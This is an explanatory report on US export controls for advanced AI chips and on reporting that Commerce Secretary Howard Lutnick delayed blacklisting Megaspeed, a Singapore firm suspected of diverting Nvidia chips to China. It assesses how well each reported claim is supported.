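# Howard Lutnick and the delayed US action against suspected Nvidia chip diversion through Megaspeed

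## What are the US chip export controls, and what does the trade blacklist do?

On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, and six other companies on its trade blacklist. Twelve days earlier, Caputo and Curi (2026) had reported in the Axios article *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that President Trump had approved action three times that year against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had delayed it. The Commerce Department denied part of that account. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and as of mid-November no charges against it or Nvidia were publicly known.

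### The controls since 2022

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, oversees exports of most American goods that have both civilian and military uses. It writes and enforces the rules, and decides on licence applications together with other departments. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it change the rules without first asking for public comment, so a new control can bind exporters on the day BIS publishes it.

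The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought advanced AI chips under these rules in October 2022. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg wrote in *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* that the rules aimed to restrict China's ability to obtain such chips, develop supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors. BIS tightened the rules a year later, and said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the purpose was to deny China the technology it would need to modernise its military. The 2023 rules covered more chips and more countries, including some that BIS considered likely transit points, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explained in *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities*.

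Whether a chip falls under the controls depends mostly on how fast it is. BIS measures this by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For a chip above the threshold, whether the seller needs a licence depends on where the chip is going and where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. In early November 2026, a seller needed a licence to send an advanced chip to China (which includes Hong Kong for this purpose), Macau or a number of other countries, and also to send one to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia.

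A company in Singapore or Malaysia with no Chinese parent could buy Nvidia chips that were barred from China, with no licence and very little paperwork. This was partly because US policy changed between administrations. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that nobody had ever enforced it.

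### The H200 policy

Until December 2025, a licence to export the strongest chips to China was almost impossible to get. BIS reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refused them unless the applicant showed good reason for approval. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China in exchange for a 25% payment to the US government. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which is older than Blackwell, but it is still powerful enough to train and run advanced AI models.

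*Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025) described the decision as a compromise between opponents of any export of advanced chips and people who feared that a ban would hand the market to Chinese chipmakers. Under an earlier compromise, Washington had let Nvidia export a weaker chip, the H20, and in August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD had agreed to hand over 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. That compromise had already failed because Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying H20s.

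BIS put the new policy into force on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, a class that takes in the H200 and AMD's MI325X, moved from the presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions are fairly heavy:

- The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, and will not use up factory capacity that American buyers need.
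- Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, on US soil, to confirm that the chips are what the application describes.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that parties the rules bar cannot use the chips over a network. The application must list remote users who are located in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are.
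- The existing bans on military uses and users still apply.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States. The manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for Shanghai has to pass through the United States first. The laboratory tests it there, and Nvidia pays the 25% as an import tariff under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. Axios, in *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips*, called the tariff largely a condition for sending the chips on to China.

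Blackwell chips and their successor, Rubin, stayed outside the policy. "We are not selling our best chips to China under any circumstance," Lutnick told a Senate committee in April, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026). BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad, even for the H200. As a result, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that applied for H200s should have expected a refusal, even though Alibaba could apply for them in Hangzhou with some hope of success.

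Few chips reached China at first after Washington permitted sales, mainly because Beijing held back purchases. Lutnick told the same Senate hearing that the Chinese government had not yet let its cloud companies buy the chips because it wanted them to invest in domestic ones. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that deliveries were still negligible, although Washington had licensed more buyers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the first deliveries had gone to ByteDance and Tencent, under import licences that the Chinese authorities granted one at a time.

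In mid-November, Nvidia could lawfully export H200 chips to China with a licence but was not shipping any. The newest figures date from 17 November, when Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. She said that it had since stopped shipping them, but not why or for how long. The Reuters report of her remarks, which AsiaOne carried as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also said that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. Most of those 600,000 cannot be part of the quarter's sales, because $2.4 billion would then work out at $4,000 a chip, a small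 fraction of the price of an H200. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, pointed out that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter.

### Sale, diversion and remote access

Little of this licensed trade is connected to Megaspeed, although news reports often conflate the two. The headline of Caputo and Curi's article refers to curbing "chip sales to China", but the action Trump had reportedly approved was aimed at companies suspected of evading the rules to get chips into China. In a licensed sale, BIS knows about the transaction and has allowed it, and there is a named buyer and a tariff receipt. Such sales were lawful in early November 2026, and stopping them would have meant reversing the president's own H200 policy, whereas blacklisting Megaspeed would not.

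Diversion means sending controlled goods to a user, place or use that the export rules do not allow. Typically, a company buys servers for a data centre in Malaysia, then trucks or flies them to Shenzhen. This was unlawful before the H200 policy and remained so afterwards, because the offence is exporting without a required licence, whatever the chip model. In a letter to Lutnick posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Elizabeth Warren and six other senators noted that in December 2025 the Justice Department announced the break-up of a network smuggling H200s into China only hours before Trump announced that Nvidia could sell them there. The senators thought this showed how reckless the new policy was. A government can legally license a trade and still prosecute people who carry it on without a licence, but the Justice Department's warnings about the danger of the chips became harder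 to reconcile with White House policy.

Remote access is the least settled of these. The chips stay in a data centre outside China, for example in Johor, and a Chinese company rents time on them over the internet, perhaps to train a model. The export rules dealt with the movement of goods, so if the data centre's owner was not Chinese and had bought the chips properly, no rule in early November 2026 expressly required a licence for renting them to a Chinese customer. The January conditions on remote users applied to H200s sold into China, not to chips in Malaysia. BIS closed most of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November.

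Some earlier remote access may still have been unlawful, though. In the November rule, BIS also made claims about the legal status of data centres that had already been serving Chinese customers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), called those claims significant but contestable. It seems that the industry treated such rentals as permitted and that BIS now disputes this for at least some of them. If Chinese customers used Megaspeed's chips remotely, the company may have broken no rule, but physically moving the same chips to China without a licence would have been a serious offence.

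### One order, before and after a listing

The trade blacklist, formally called the Entity List, names foreign parties that may not receive covered US goods without a licence. BIS adds a company by publishing a rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The End-User Review Committee decides which companies to add. Commerce chairs the committee, and the State, Defense and Energy departments are members, with the Treasury joining where appropriate. A listing is legally a licence requirement, though applications will nearly always be denied, and news reports tend to describe it as a ban. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026), for example, described Megaspeed as barred from US-made semiconductors.

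Suppose a Singaporean-owned cloud company in Singapore orders 100 servers in early November 2026 for a data centre in Johor. Each server holds eight Blackwell chips, and a manufacturer in Taiwan assembles them. US export rules still apply because they cover advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

The seller checks the Entity List and doesn't find the buyer. It asks who owns the buyer and where the servers will run. The buyer has no Chinese parent and shipping to Malaysia requires no licence, so the seller ships the servers. If the seller had known that the servers would go on to Shenzhen, it would have needed a licence, which it would almost certainly not have got for Blackwell chips. But this requirement depends on what the seller knows, and a buyer who plans to divert the servers is unlikely to tell the seller.

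Now suppose that BIS lists the company before the order goes out, on the terms it later gave Megaspeed. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes those terms from the listing rule: a licence requirement for all items subject to the Export Administration Regulations, BIS's rulebook, and a presumption of denial. The seller's check now finds a match, and the order stops. The seller can apply for a licence, but officials would refuse it unless persuaded otherwise. The requirement covers far more than AI chips, so even an American-made power supply for a server that has been running in Johor for a year needs a licence. BIS also withdraws most licence exceptions for listed companies. These exceptions normally let exporters ship goods without applying for a licence.

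Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, wrote in Singapore's Straits Times that US companies need a licence to deal with listed firms. The requirement also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country whenever a listed company is a party to the transaction, so a reseller in Kuala Lumpur that buys servers to pass on to a listed company needs a licence too. The controls are weaker against sister companies that BIS has not listed. BIS's affiliates rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by a listed one, but BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. Without it, BIS has to find and name each related company separately.

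The timing of a listing can matter down to the day. When BIS previously blacklisted 24 other companies, it let goods already aboard a carrier complete their journey under the old terms, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in *Export Restrictions Imposed on 24 Entities*. BIS also does not seize the servers that reached Johor before the listing, and the company can keep renting them out, subject now to the November rule on remote access. A delay of months in listing a company can therefore have lasting effects, because the company keeps whatever it buys in the meantime.

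A listing also requires much less proof than a criminal conviction. BIS justified the November additions by citing a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or might become involved in diversion, and did not state that any diversion had taken place. The committee could therefore, in principle, have acted on suspicion long before prosecutors had a case.

### The officials

Six officials recur in the reporting on the delay:

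- **Howard Lutnick**, Secretary of Commerce, heads the department that contains BIS.
- **Jeffrey Kessler**, Under Secretary of Commerce, runs BIS and answers to Lutnick.
- **Scott Bessent**, Secretary of the Treasury, helps to lead the trade talks with China and, according to Axios, pressed Lutnick to list Megaspeed.
- **Marco Rubio** is both Secretary of State and National Security Adviser, and oversaw an intelligence memo about Megaspeed that, as Curi and Caputo reported in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (2026), reached Lutnick in May.
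- **Pete Hegseth**, Secretary of Defense, runs another of the departments with a seat on the End-User Review Committee.
- **Jamieson Greer**, the US Trade Representative, negotiates with China alongside Bessent.

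## What did Axios report about the three approvals?

The account of the three approvals comes from two stories by Axios reporters Marc Caputo and Maria Curi, both published on 11 November 2026. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, published shortly after 10 a.m. Washington time, described a White House meeting on Thursday 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. At the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. The story did not mention a decision by Trump. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, published at about 4 p.m., reported that the same officials went from the meeting to the Oval Office, where Trump approved action. It added that he had approved action twice before, in May and in August.

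For the afternoon story, Caputo and Curi interviewed six "high-level sources" who had been briefed on the discussions or, in some cases, had heard them. They did not name the sources or say how many had been present or which of the approvals each knew about. Several of the most vivid lines come from a single source. The dialogue is therefore what people remembered, or had heard from others, up to six days later. The Commerce Department denies that Bessent confronted Lutnick at all.

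### Pressure from autumn 2025

Curi and Caputo reported in the morning story that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick and his top advisers to act against Megaspeed since the autumn of 2025, and that Commerce had refused. Some of that pressure came in meetings of cabinet secretaries' deputies, where officials repeatedly warned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about the company. Kessler replied, "That's a decision for the secretary." Curi and Caputo added that quote and the Commerce Department's denial within three hours of first publishing the story. The New York Times gave a similar account the same day. In *Trump Officials Clashed Over Firm at Heart of Nvidia Affair*, Swanson and Mickle (2026) wrote that Kessler had put off acting at a deputies' meeting because the decision was Lutnick's.

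Sources also told Axios that Lutnick had spent the past year "undoing" other officials' efforts to hold Megaspeed accountable, because he worried about escalating the trade war with China. This is a stronger charge than refusing to act, since it implies that Lutnick reversed measures already under way, but Axios gave no example.

Axios reviewed the Federal Register, which anyone can check, and found that Commerce had not added any company to the Entity List in more than a year. So Megaspeed was not the only company to escape a listing in that time, and a general freeze would have kept it off the list even if nobody at Commerce had taken a special interest in it.

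### The May memo and the first approval

In May 2026 a highly classified memo gave the officials who wanted action a new argument. The memo, whose drafting Marco Rubio oversaw, warned about a relationship between Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and Alice Huang of Megaspeed, whom US intelligence suspects of working for China. China has denied the spying allegations. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Commerce Department received national security warning on Nvidia CEO affair*, reported on 10 November that the memo drew on surveillance of Alice Huang and on an investigation into suspected chip smuggling by her company. It circulated before Trump's trip to China on 13–15 May. Multiple sources told them that Lutnick was among the recipients, and a source in the next morning's story said that someone had handed it to him personally.

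The memo's information about Megaspeed matters more for export controls than its information about Jensen Huang, but the stories describe the memo slightly differently. The story of 10 November and the afternoon story of 11 November present it chiefly as a warning about the relationship, while the source in the morning story described it as outlining the problems with Megaspeed. A warning about an executive's personal contacts might lead the White House to keep him off a presidential trip, but it would not obviously require BIS to act, as evidence that a customer was smuggling chips would. The government has not released the memo, and Caputo and Curi did not report whether it recommended a listing.

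At a later meeting, which Axios did not date, Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and White House officials pressed Lutnick and Kessler to act, "and they were refusing," according to one source.

Caputo and Curi place Trump's first approval in May too, but they did not report whether it came before or after this meeting. If Trump had already approved action, two Commerce officials were refusing to carry out a presidential decision. If he had not, they were arguing against a proposal that was still open, which is normal for officials to do in a meeting.

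The Axios stories also leave it unclear whether the memo influenced the approval. Caputo and Curi never wrote that it persuaded Trump, though a reader could easily conclude that it did because they mention it just after listing the approvals. Trump said on 9 November that intelligence officials might have shown him the memo, but that "it didn't make much of an impact on me." When a reporter asked him the same day whether he had known about the relationship at the time of the China trip, he said he had not heard about it then, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a log of press reports and official statements. The New York Times, by contrast, reported that Rubio had warned him directly aboard Air Force One. Trump could have approved action in May because of the smuggling investigation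 alone, without taking in the warning about Jensen Huang.

Commerce was also licensing H200 sales to China that spring, which was a separate matter from diversion. Reuters reported one round of approvals on 14 May, while Trump was in China. Curi and Caputo wrote that the memo raised questions about how Commerce had weighed the security risks of such sales. Some of the licences were older than the memo, though. Nvidia had disclosed one in February, and Jensen Huang had spoken in March of licences covering Chinese customers.

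### August

Axios reported almost nothing about the second approval beyond the month. Caputo and Curi did not give an exact date, say where it happened or who took part, quote Trump, or describe what Commerce did afterwards. The number of approvals is also slightly uncertain, because they wrote in one place that Trump had acted for the third time that year and in another that he had done so "at least" three times.

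An official who accused Lutnick of "stalling it out" said Lutnick had previously met Trump in private to change his mind about the export limit. This is the only clue to what may have happened between the approvals, and Caputo and Curi did not report when the meeting took place, which approval it concerned or whether it worked.

The account doesn't establish whether Lutnick changed Trump's mind, which is probably its most important gap. If Lutnick persuaded Trump to withdraw an earlier approval or to wait, then the president had changed his own decision and Lutnick had won the argument, even if this annoyed his colleagues. If Trump did not change his mind and Commerce still took no action, Lutnick was defying him. The officials who spoke to Axios plainly saw the private meeting as part of a pattern of obstruction, but they were on the other side of the dispute and may not have known what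 Trump told Lutnick in private.

### 5 November

Axios described only the third approval in detail. By then, the reports about Jensen Huang and Alice Huang had made Megaspeed a public problem for the administration. Lutnick met Bessent, Hegseth, Rubio and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in the White House Situation Room.

"How come Megaspeed isn't on the entities list?" Bessent asked, according to a source who had received a briefing on the meeting. There are three published versions of Lutnick's answer:

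- In the morning story, Curi and Caputo reported that he stammered and then said, "I don't know. I'll look into it."
- In the afternoon story, Caputo and Curi reported that the group sided with Bessent, and that Lutnick appeared to agree but then muttered, "I need to check with the president."
- Swanson and Mickle, citing people briefed on the exchange, reported him as answering that Commerce could now move quickly to put restrictions on Megaspeed in place.

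All three versions could describe one conversation in which Lutnick first deflected the question, then gave way, then hedged, though they leave rather different impressions. He sounds ready to act in the Times version. But a source with long experience of the chip dispute told Axios that "I'll look into it" was "bullshit", because Lutnick had been resisting action ever since he received the memo.

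The remark about checking with the president worried the others. They had believed several times before that Commerce was about to impose the controls, and then nothing had happened. So one person in the room replied, "Great. Why don't we do it today?"

At around 5 p.m. the group went to the Oval Office. Trump telephoned Elon Musk, whom Caputo and Curi described as a tech adviser, and Musk supported Rubio, Bessent, Greer and Hegseth. Lutnick warned that the action "will start a trade war with China." According to one source, the others answered that China was already doing the things he was warning about, but Axios did not quote the source on what those things were. Bessent and Greer, who both disagreed with Lutnick, were the administration's negotiators with Beijing. Lutnick was now the only one objecting, and Trump decided to go ahead, saying "Let's get it done."

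Axios did not report why Trump wanted Musk's opinion or what reasons Musk gave. It is also unclear how much the call mattered, since four of the five officials present already wanted to go ahead.

After they left the Oval Office, Lutnick said, "I'll develop some options and come back." One source recalled that the others told him the president had already decided and that he should carry out the decision. The source added, "Well, it still hasn't happened."

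That was still accurate on 11 November. The listing that Revell reported came 18 days after the Oval Office meeting. Lutnick had had six days, including a weekend, when Axios published, which is not long for a department to draft, clear and publish a rule. On its own, the November episode is fairly weak evidence of stalling. It looks much worse if Trump had already approved the same thing in May and August, but Axios reported least about those two approvals.

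### What had Trump approved?

Caputo and Curi described what Trump approved as a crackdown on companies suspected of diverting chips, as action against suspected diversions, and as imposing "the export controls". They did not quote an order or mention a signed document, and the only company they named as a target was Megaspeed. Their descriptions would fit adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, listing a group of companies, or writing a new rule on remote access. They also did not report whether Trump approved the same measure each time.

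This affects how to interpret Lutnick's offer of "options". If the decision was to list Megaspeed, little was left to develop, and the offer is hard to explain except as a way to delay. If Trump had only told his officials to get tough on diversion, somebody still had to choose the companies and the legal tool, and a department that came back with options would be doing its job. The sources who spoke to Axios took the first view. Commerce would not immediately comment on this part of the story, so the story does not include Lutnick's understanding of what Trump had told him to do.

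Axios returned to the subject on each of the next two days. In *Trump sticks by Commerce Secretary Lutnick despite Nvidia inaction*, Curi (2026) reported on 12 November that a White House official had expressed the president's "complete confidence" in Lutnick. The official praised Lutnick's record on trade and tariffs but, in the remarks Curi quoted, neither confirmed nor disputed the three approvals. Curi attributed the charge of delay to "a view within the administration", which is more cautious than the previous day's headline. She also reported that Commerce had not confirmed on the record whether Lutnick had seen the May memo, though two officials told her the department must have had it.

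The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the Treasury, the State Department, the Defense Department and the US Trade Representative had favoured putting Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). According to Axios, the heads of the same four bodies had argued against Lutnick in the Oval Office. Bessent also said, "My deputy has been pushing this for months" (Catalini and Rugaber, *Nvidia Scandal Sparks Trump Cabinet Split*, Associated Press), which fits the earlier reports of arguments in the deputies' meetings.

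Bessent's comments make it more likely that the action under discussion was a listing of Megaspeed, at least by November, but they do not establish that Trump had ordered one. In the remarks that Axios and the Associated Press quoted, Bessent described departments that agreed with each other and a Commerce Department that had not acted, and he did not mention a presidential decision. He may have wanted to keep Trump out of a quarrel between two cabinet members, but his remarks would also fit a long disagreement among departments that Trump had not resolved. The claim that Trump had settled the matter in May and August still rested on Axios's unnamed sources.

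## How well is the account supported?

Several news organisations with their own sources reported much of the quarrel that Axios described: Bessent's challenge to Lutnick over Megaspeed, the months of pressure from other departments, and Lutnick's warnings about a trade war. The claim that Trump approved action three times has much less support.

### Who did their own reporting?

Some of the coverage that followed the Axios stories only repeated them. Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026) credited Axios in its headline and summary. *Lutnick stalled Trump's crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026), which the Indian newspaper Business Standard put online about five hours after Axios published, did not mention Axios in either place. Its summary stated as fact that Trump had authorised a crackdown for the third time that year. Such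 reports all go back to the same six unnamed people, though a reader who saw several of the headlines might take them for separate confirmations.

The New York Times did its own reporting on the clash of 5 November. Swanson and Mickle relied on people briefed on the exchange, who asked for anonymity because the discussions were private. In their version, Lutnick said Commerce could now move quickly. This is kinder to him than either reply Axios published, so the Times probably had at least one source that Axios did not, though the two outlets may have shared others. The Times's sources heard about the exchange secondhand, as did the source who gave Axios Bessent's question, so both accounts could come from one participant who told colleagues about it afterwards.

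A second Times story, on 12 November, covered the longer dispute. Lutnick had "frequently clashed with top officials" over the past year about Nvidia's sales to Asia, according to the story as quoted in Political Wire's *Howard Lutnick Took Softer Line On Nvidia* (2026). Rogelberg's Fortune article, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (2026), adds that the Times reported Lutnick had told senior White House officials that export restrictions would inflame the trade war, and had insisted on talking to Trump about China's access to chips. Both points match what Axios's sources said about him, including the muttered remark about checking with the president.

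The same Times story reported that administration officials had approached the software company Oracle about cancelling a deal unrelated to Megaspeed, a $7 billion agreement to lease chips to Tencent. Kessler objected that Lutnick had problems with a cancellation because it would stop the shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Lutnick reportedly said he did not understand the rush. The episode is a second case of Kessler citing Lutnick's wishes against other officials, which makes the reports about the deputies' meetings more believable. It is not evidence about smuggling, because leasing chips to a Chinese company gives it remote access to them and does not divert them.

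The Financial Times separately reported that Commerce was delaying a listing, and Curi and Caputo cited that report in their 11 November story. A Chinese-language summary from Hong Kong, 信報財經新聞's *黃仁勳出軌丨美商務部據報推遲將Megaspeed列貿易黑名單*, gives its main points. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the Defense, State, Energy and Treasury departments all supported blacklisting Megaspeed, and that Commerce had put it off, saying it needed more information. Those four, counting the Treasury, are the other members of the End-User Review Committee, so by this account Commerce was alone in delaying the listing.

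The reason Commerce reportedly gave also differs from the one in the Axios stories. Commerce reportedly wanted more information before blacklisting Megaspeed, which may mean that it was stalling or that it thought the evidence was thin. In Axios's account, Lutnick was concerned about China's reaction, and more evidence against Megaspeed would not have addressed that concern. He could have held both views, or Commerce could have asked for more information because that was easier to defend than citing China's reaction.

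### Did anyone else report the three approvals?

The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*, published on 17 November, cited a Washington Post report that Trump had directed Lutnick three times to pursue additional restrictions on chip exports and that Lutnick had pushed back, warning of a trade war. The Washington Post referred to this report again in *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026), which said Trump had "previously directed" Lutnick to pursue restrictions but did not say how many times.

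Neither article makes clear whether the Post had its own sources for this. The number of occasions and the warning about a trade war both match the Axios story, so the Post may only have repeated it. But newspapers usually credit a rival when they have nothing of their own, and the Post credited itself. That is some reason to think a second newsroom had heard about the approvals, though the sources could again have been the same people.

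Even if the Post did have separate sources, its wording leaves the choice of measure as open as Axios's does.

### What did the Commerce Department deny?

Commerce spokesperson Kristen Eichamer responded to the first Axios story of 11 November by saying, "This is false. Secretary Bessent and Secretary Lutnick had no such conversation." Her statement covers only that conversation and does not deny that officials met in the Situation Room that day, that other departments wanted Megaspeed listed, or that Lutnick had resisted.

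Eichamer's first denial also could not have covered the three approvals, because the first Axios story did not mention them. Axios asked about the approvals for its second story a few hours later. Eichamer again denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and, Axios reported, "would not immediately comment on the other allegations." News reports that Commerce denied the account are therefore accurate only about the confrontation.

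Little can be concluded from Commerce's failure to comment within one afternoon. A spokesperson may need time to ask the secretary what happened, and may not want to speak for the president about a meeting in the Oval Office. But over the next week Commerce also didn't answer requests for comment from the Wall Street Journal, Fortune and the Washington Post, and by then a short deadline was no longer a good explanation. Those publications were working on somewhat different stories, so the silence is still only weak evidence that Commerce had no good answer.

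Even on the confrontation, Commerce's "no such conversation" could mean that the two men never discussed Megaspeed or that they discussed it more calmly than Axios described. The first reading is hard to reconcile with the Times's report, in which Lutnick gave Bessent a fairly cooperative answer. When CNBC interviewed Bessent on 13 November, he said, "We don't repeat conversations in the Situation Room," according to Rogelberg. He could have backed up Commerce's denial but did not, though a careful official would give the same answer about a conversation that never took place. On balance, the exchange probably happened in some form.

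### What has Bessent said on the record?

Bessent's CNBC interview is the best evidence of the delay, because he spoke on the record and other departments could contradict him. "There was coordination," he said, before naming the four bodies that had favoured a listing. Reuters' *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed* (2026) and other outlets reported the same list. Both Bessent and the Financial Times named the Treasury, State and Defense, but Bessent left out Energy, which the Financial Times had listed, and included the US Trade Representative, who has no seat on the committee.

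He did not say why Commerce had held back, and told viewers to ask the department about its "internal processes". Lotz noted that he also did not deny the reports of tension with Lutnick. Catalini and Rugaber, writing for the Associated Press, called his comments an unusually public rebuke of a fellow cabinet member.

Bessent is not a neutral witness, since he was defending his own department's record during a scandal. But he would have risked a lot by inventing a position for three other agencies, whose heads had all reportedly been in the room with him eight days earlier.

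### What have Trump and the White House said?

On 12 November the White House expressed "complete confidence" in Lutnick, in a statement quoted by Curi. The same day, two people familiar with the situation told Reuters that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push him out (*White House weighs Commerce Secretary Lutnick's ouster amid Nvidia export concerns*, 2026). Both can be true, because officials can discuss a dismissal that the president does not want. On 16 November, Arcand (2026) reported for the conservative site Townhall, in *Trump Isn't Considering Swapping Out This Cabinet Secretary*, that Trump had confirmed he had no plans to replace Lutnick. *Trump Is Not Going to Pin Nvidia Blame on Lutnick — For Now*, a scathing commentary from the left-leaning site Talking Points Memo, took much the same view of the president's position.

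Trump's support for Lutnick is a little surprising if the Axios account is correct, because a president would probably show some annoyance at a subordinate who had ignored his decision three times. But Trump may have tolerated the delay, or wanted to avoid drawing more attention to the scandal by dismissing Lutnick.

His own remarks on 16 November are a bigger problem for the account. As he left for Asia, reporters asked him about the dispute over chip exports. "If you did do something, you could have a blow-up with China," he said, adding that he understood both sides and that "I'll make a decision." Eleven days earlier, he had reportedly told his officials to get it done. Lutnick had reportedly raised the same danger in the Oval Office. He then called the disagreement "two different views" and said, "You can't say either is wrong or right."

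Trump may never have made a firm decision, and officials who wanted action may have heard a firmer yes than he had given. Or he may have decided on 5 November and then wavered. However, as Waldvogel and colleagues pointed out, his remarks came only hours after the White House had ordered Commerce to restrict remote access to chips. So he spoke that morning of a decision still to come, when his administration had just made a major one. He may have been softening the news before a meeting with Xi Jinping, in which case his remarks are weak evidence of what he had approved in private.

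The next day Trump played down the quarrel again and said of his advisers, "They've handled it very well." In these remarks he neither confirmed nor denied the approvals Axios had reported. Lutnick's side is known mainly from Eichamer's denial and other people's accounts of what Lutnick said in private, though he has agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December.

### Who gains from the story?

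Bessent and Lutnick were rivals before either joined the cabinet. Lutnick co-chaired Trump's transition team after the 2024 election and helped oversee the main appointments, but he then sought the Treasury job himself. Waldvogel and colleagues wrote that the two men lobbied for it for about two weeks before Trump chose Bessent, and that they had competed ever since to be the administration's dominant economic figure. People close to Bessent therefore had a reason, apart from any concern about chips, to talk to reporters about Lutnick's failures.

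The scandal also gave others a reason to blame Lutnick. Schwartz, McGraw and Dawsey reported in *Lutnick Fights for His Job as Trump Aides Blame Him* (Wall Street Journal, 2026) that some of Trump's top advisers had begun to shift the blame for the affair onto him. The Journal's sources attributed this to his efforts to stall chip restrictions, his long relationship with Jensen Huang and his existing tensions with colleagues. Some of Trump's political allies had already suggested that the president remove Lutnick.

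The account also reflects fairly well on Trump. By mid-November the White House faced the question of why the government had done nothing about Megaspeed after the May memo. Most of the blame falls on Lutnick if Trump approved action three times and Lutnick held it up, but much more of it falls on Trump if he heard the arguments in May and August and let the matter drop. Officials loyal to Trump would prefer the first version even if they had no quarrel with Lutnick.

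Having six sources strengthens the account less than it might seem to. Axios reports that every official who went to the Oval Office on 5 November except Lutnick wanted to go ahead, so a participant who spoke to reporters probably opposed him. Some of the six knew of the discussions only from briefings. If one participant briefed several of them, the account could rest on only two or three witnesses.

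None of this makes the account false. Rivals often leak information because it is true and damaging. The claims that outsiders could check have held up well: the Federal Register showed that Commerce had listed no company in more than a year, and Bessent confirmed the dispute under his own name two days after Axios published. The bias is more likely in what the sources left out. Someone who wanted to show that Lutnick had defied Trump would have little reason to mention that the president had hesitated, or had later told Lutnick to wait.

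### Claim by claim

The reported approval of 5 November is more credible than those of May and August. Axios gave a time, a place and a list of participants, and its sources were recalling events less than a week old. Later government actions are also consistent with an approval. The White House ordered the remote-access rule within eleven days, and on 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Public pressure might have produced both measures anyway. The reports of the May and August approvals lack comparable detail, and no government action followed either one.

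| Claim | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce listed no company for more than a year before 11 November | The Federal Register, a public record that Axios reviewed | Established |
| Other departments had wanted Megaspeed listed for months | Bessent on the record; unnamed sources in the Financial Times and Axios | Strong, though Bessent has an interest |
| Kessler left the decision to Lutnick | Unnamed sources in Axios and, separately, Swanson and Mickle | Fairly strong |
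| Bessent challenged Lutnick about Megaspeed on 5 November | Unnamed sources in Axios and the Times; Commerce denies it | Probable, but the exact words are uncertain |
| Lutnick warned that restrictions would worsen the trade war | Unnamed sources in Axios and the Times; also in the Washington Post | Fairly strong as a general position; the Oval Office quote is from Axios alone |
| Trump approved action on 5 November | Axios's unnamed sources, perhaps the Post's; later government action fits | More likely than not, but what he approved is unclear |
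| Trump approved action in May and August | Axios's unnamed sources; the Post reportedly also counted three directions to Lutnick | Possible, but unconfirmed |
| Lutnick met Trump privately to change his mind | One unnamed official in Axios; the Times reported that he insisted on talking to Trump | Plausible; the result is unknown |
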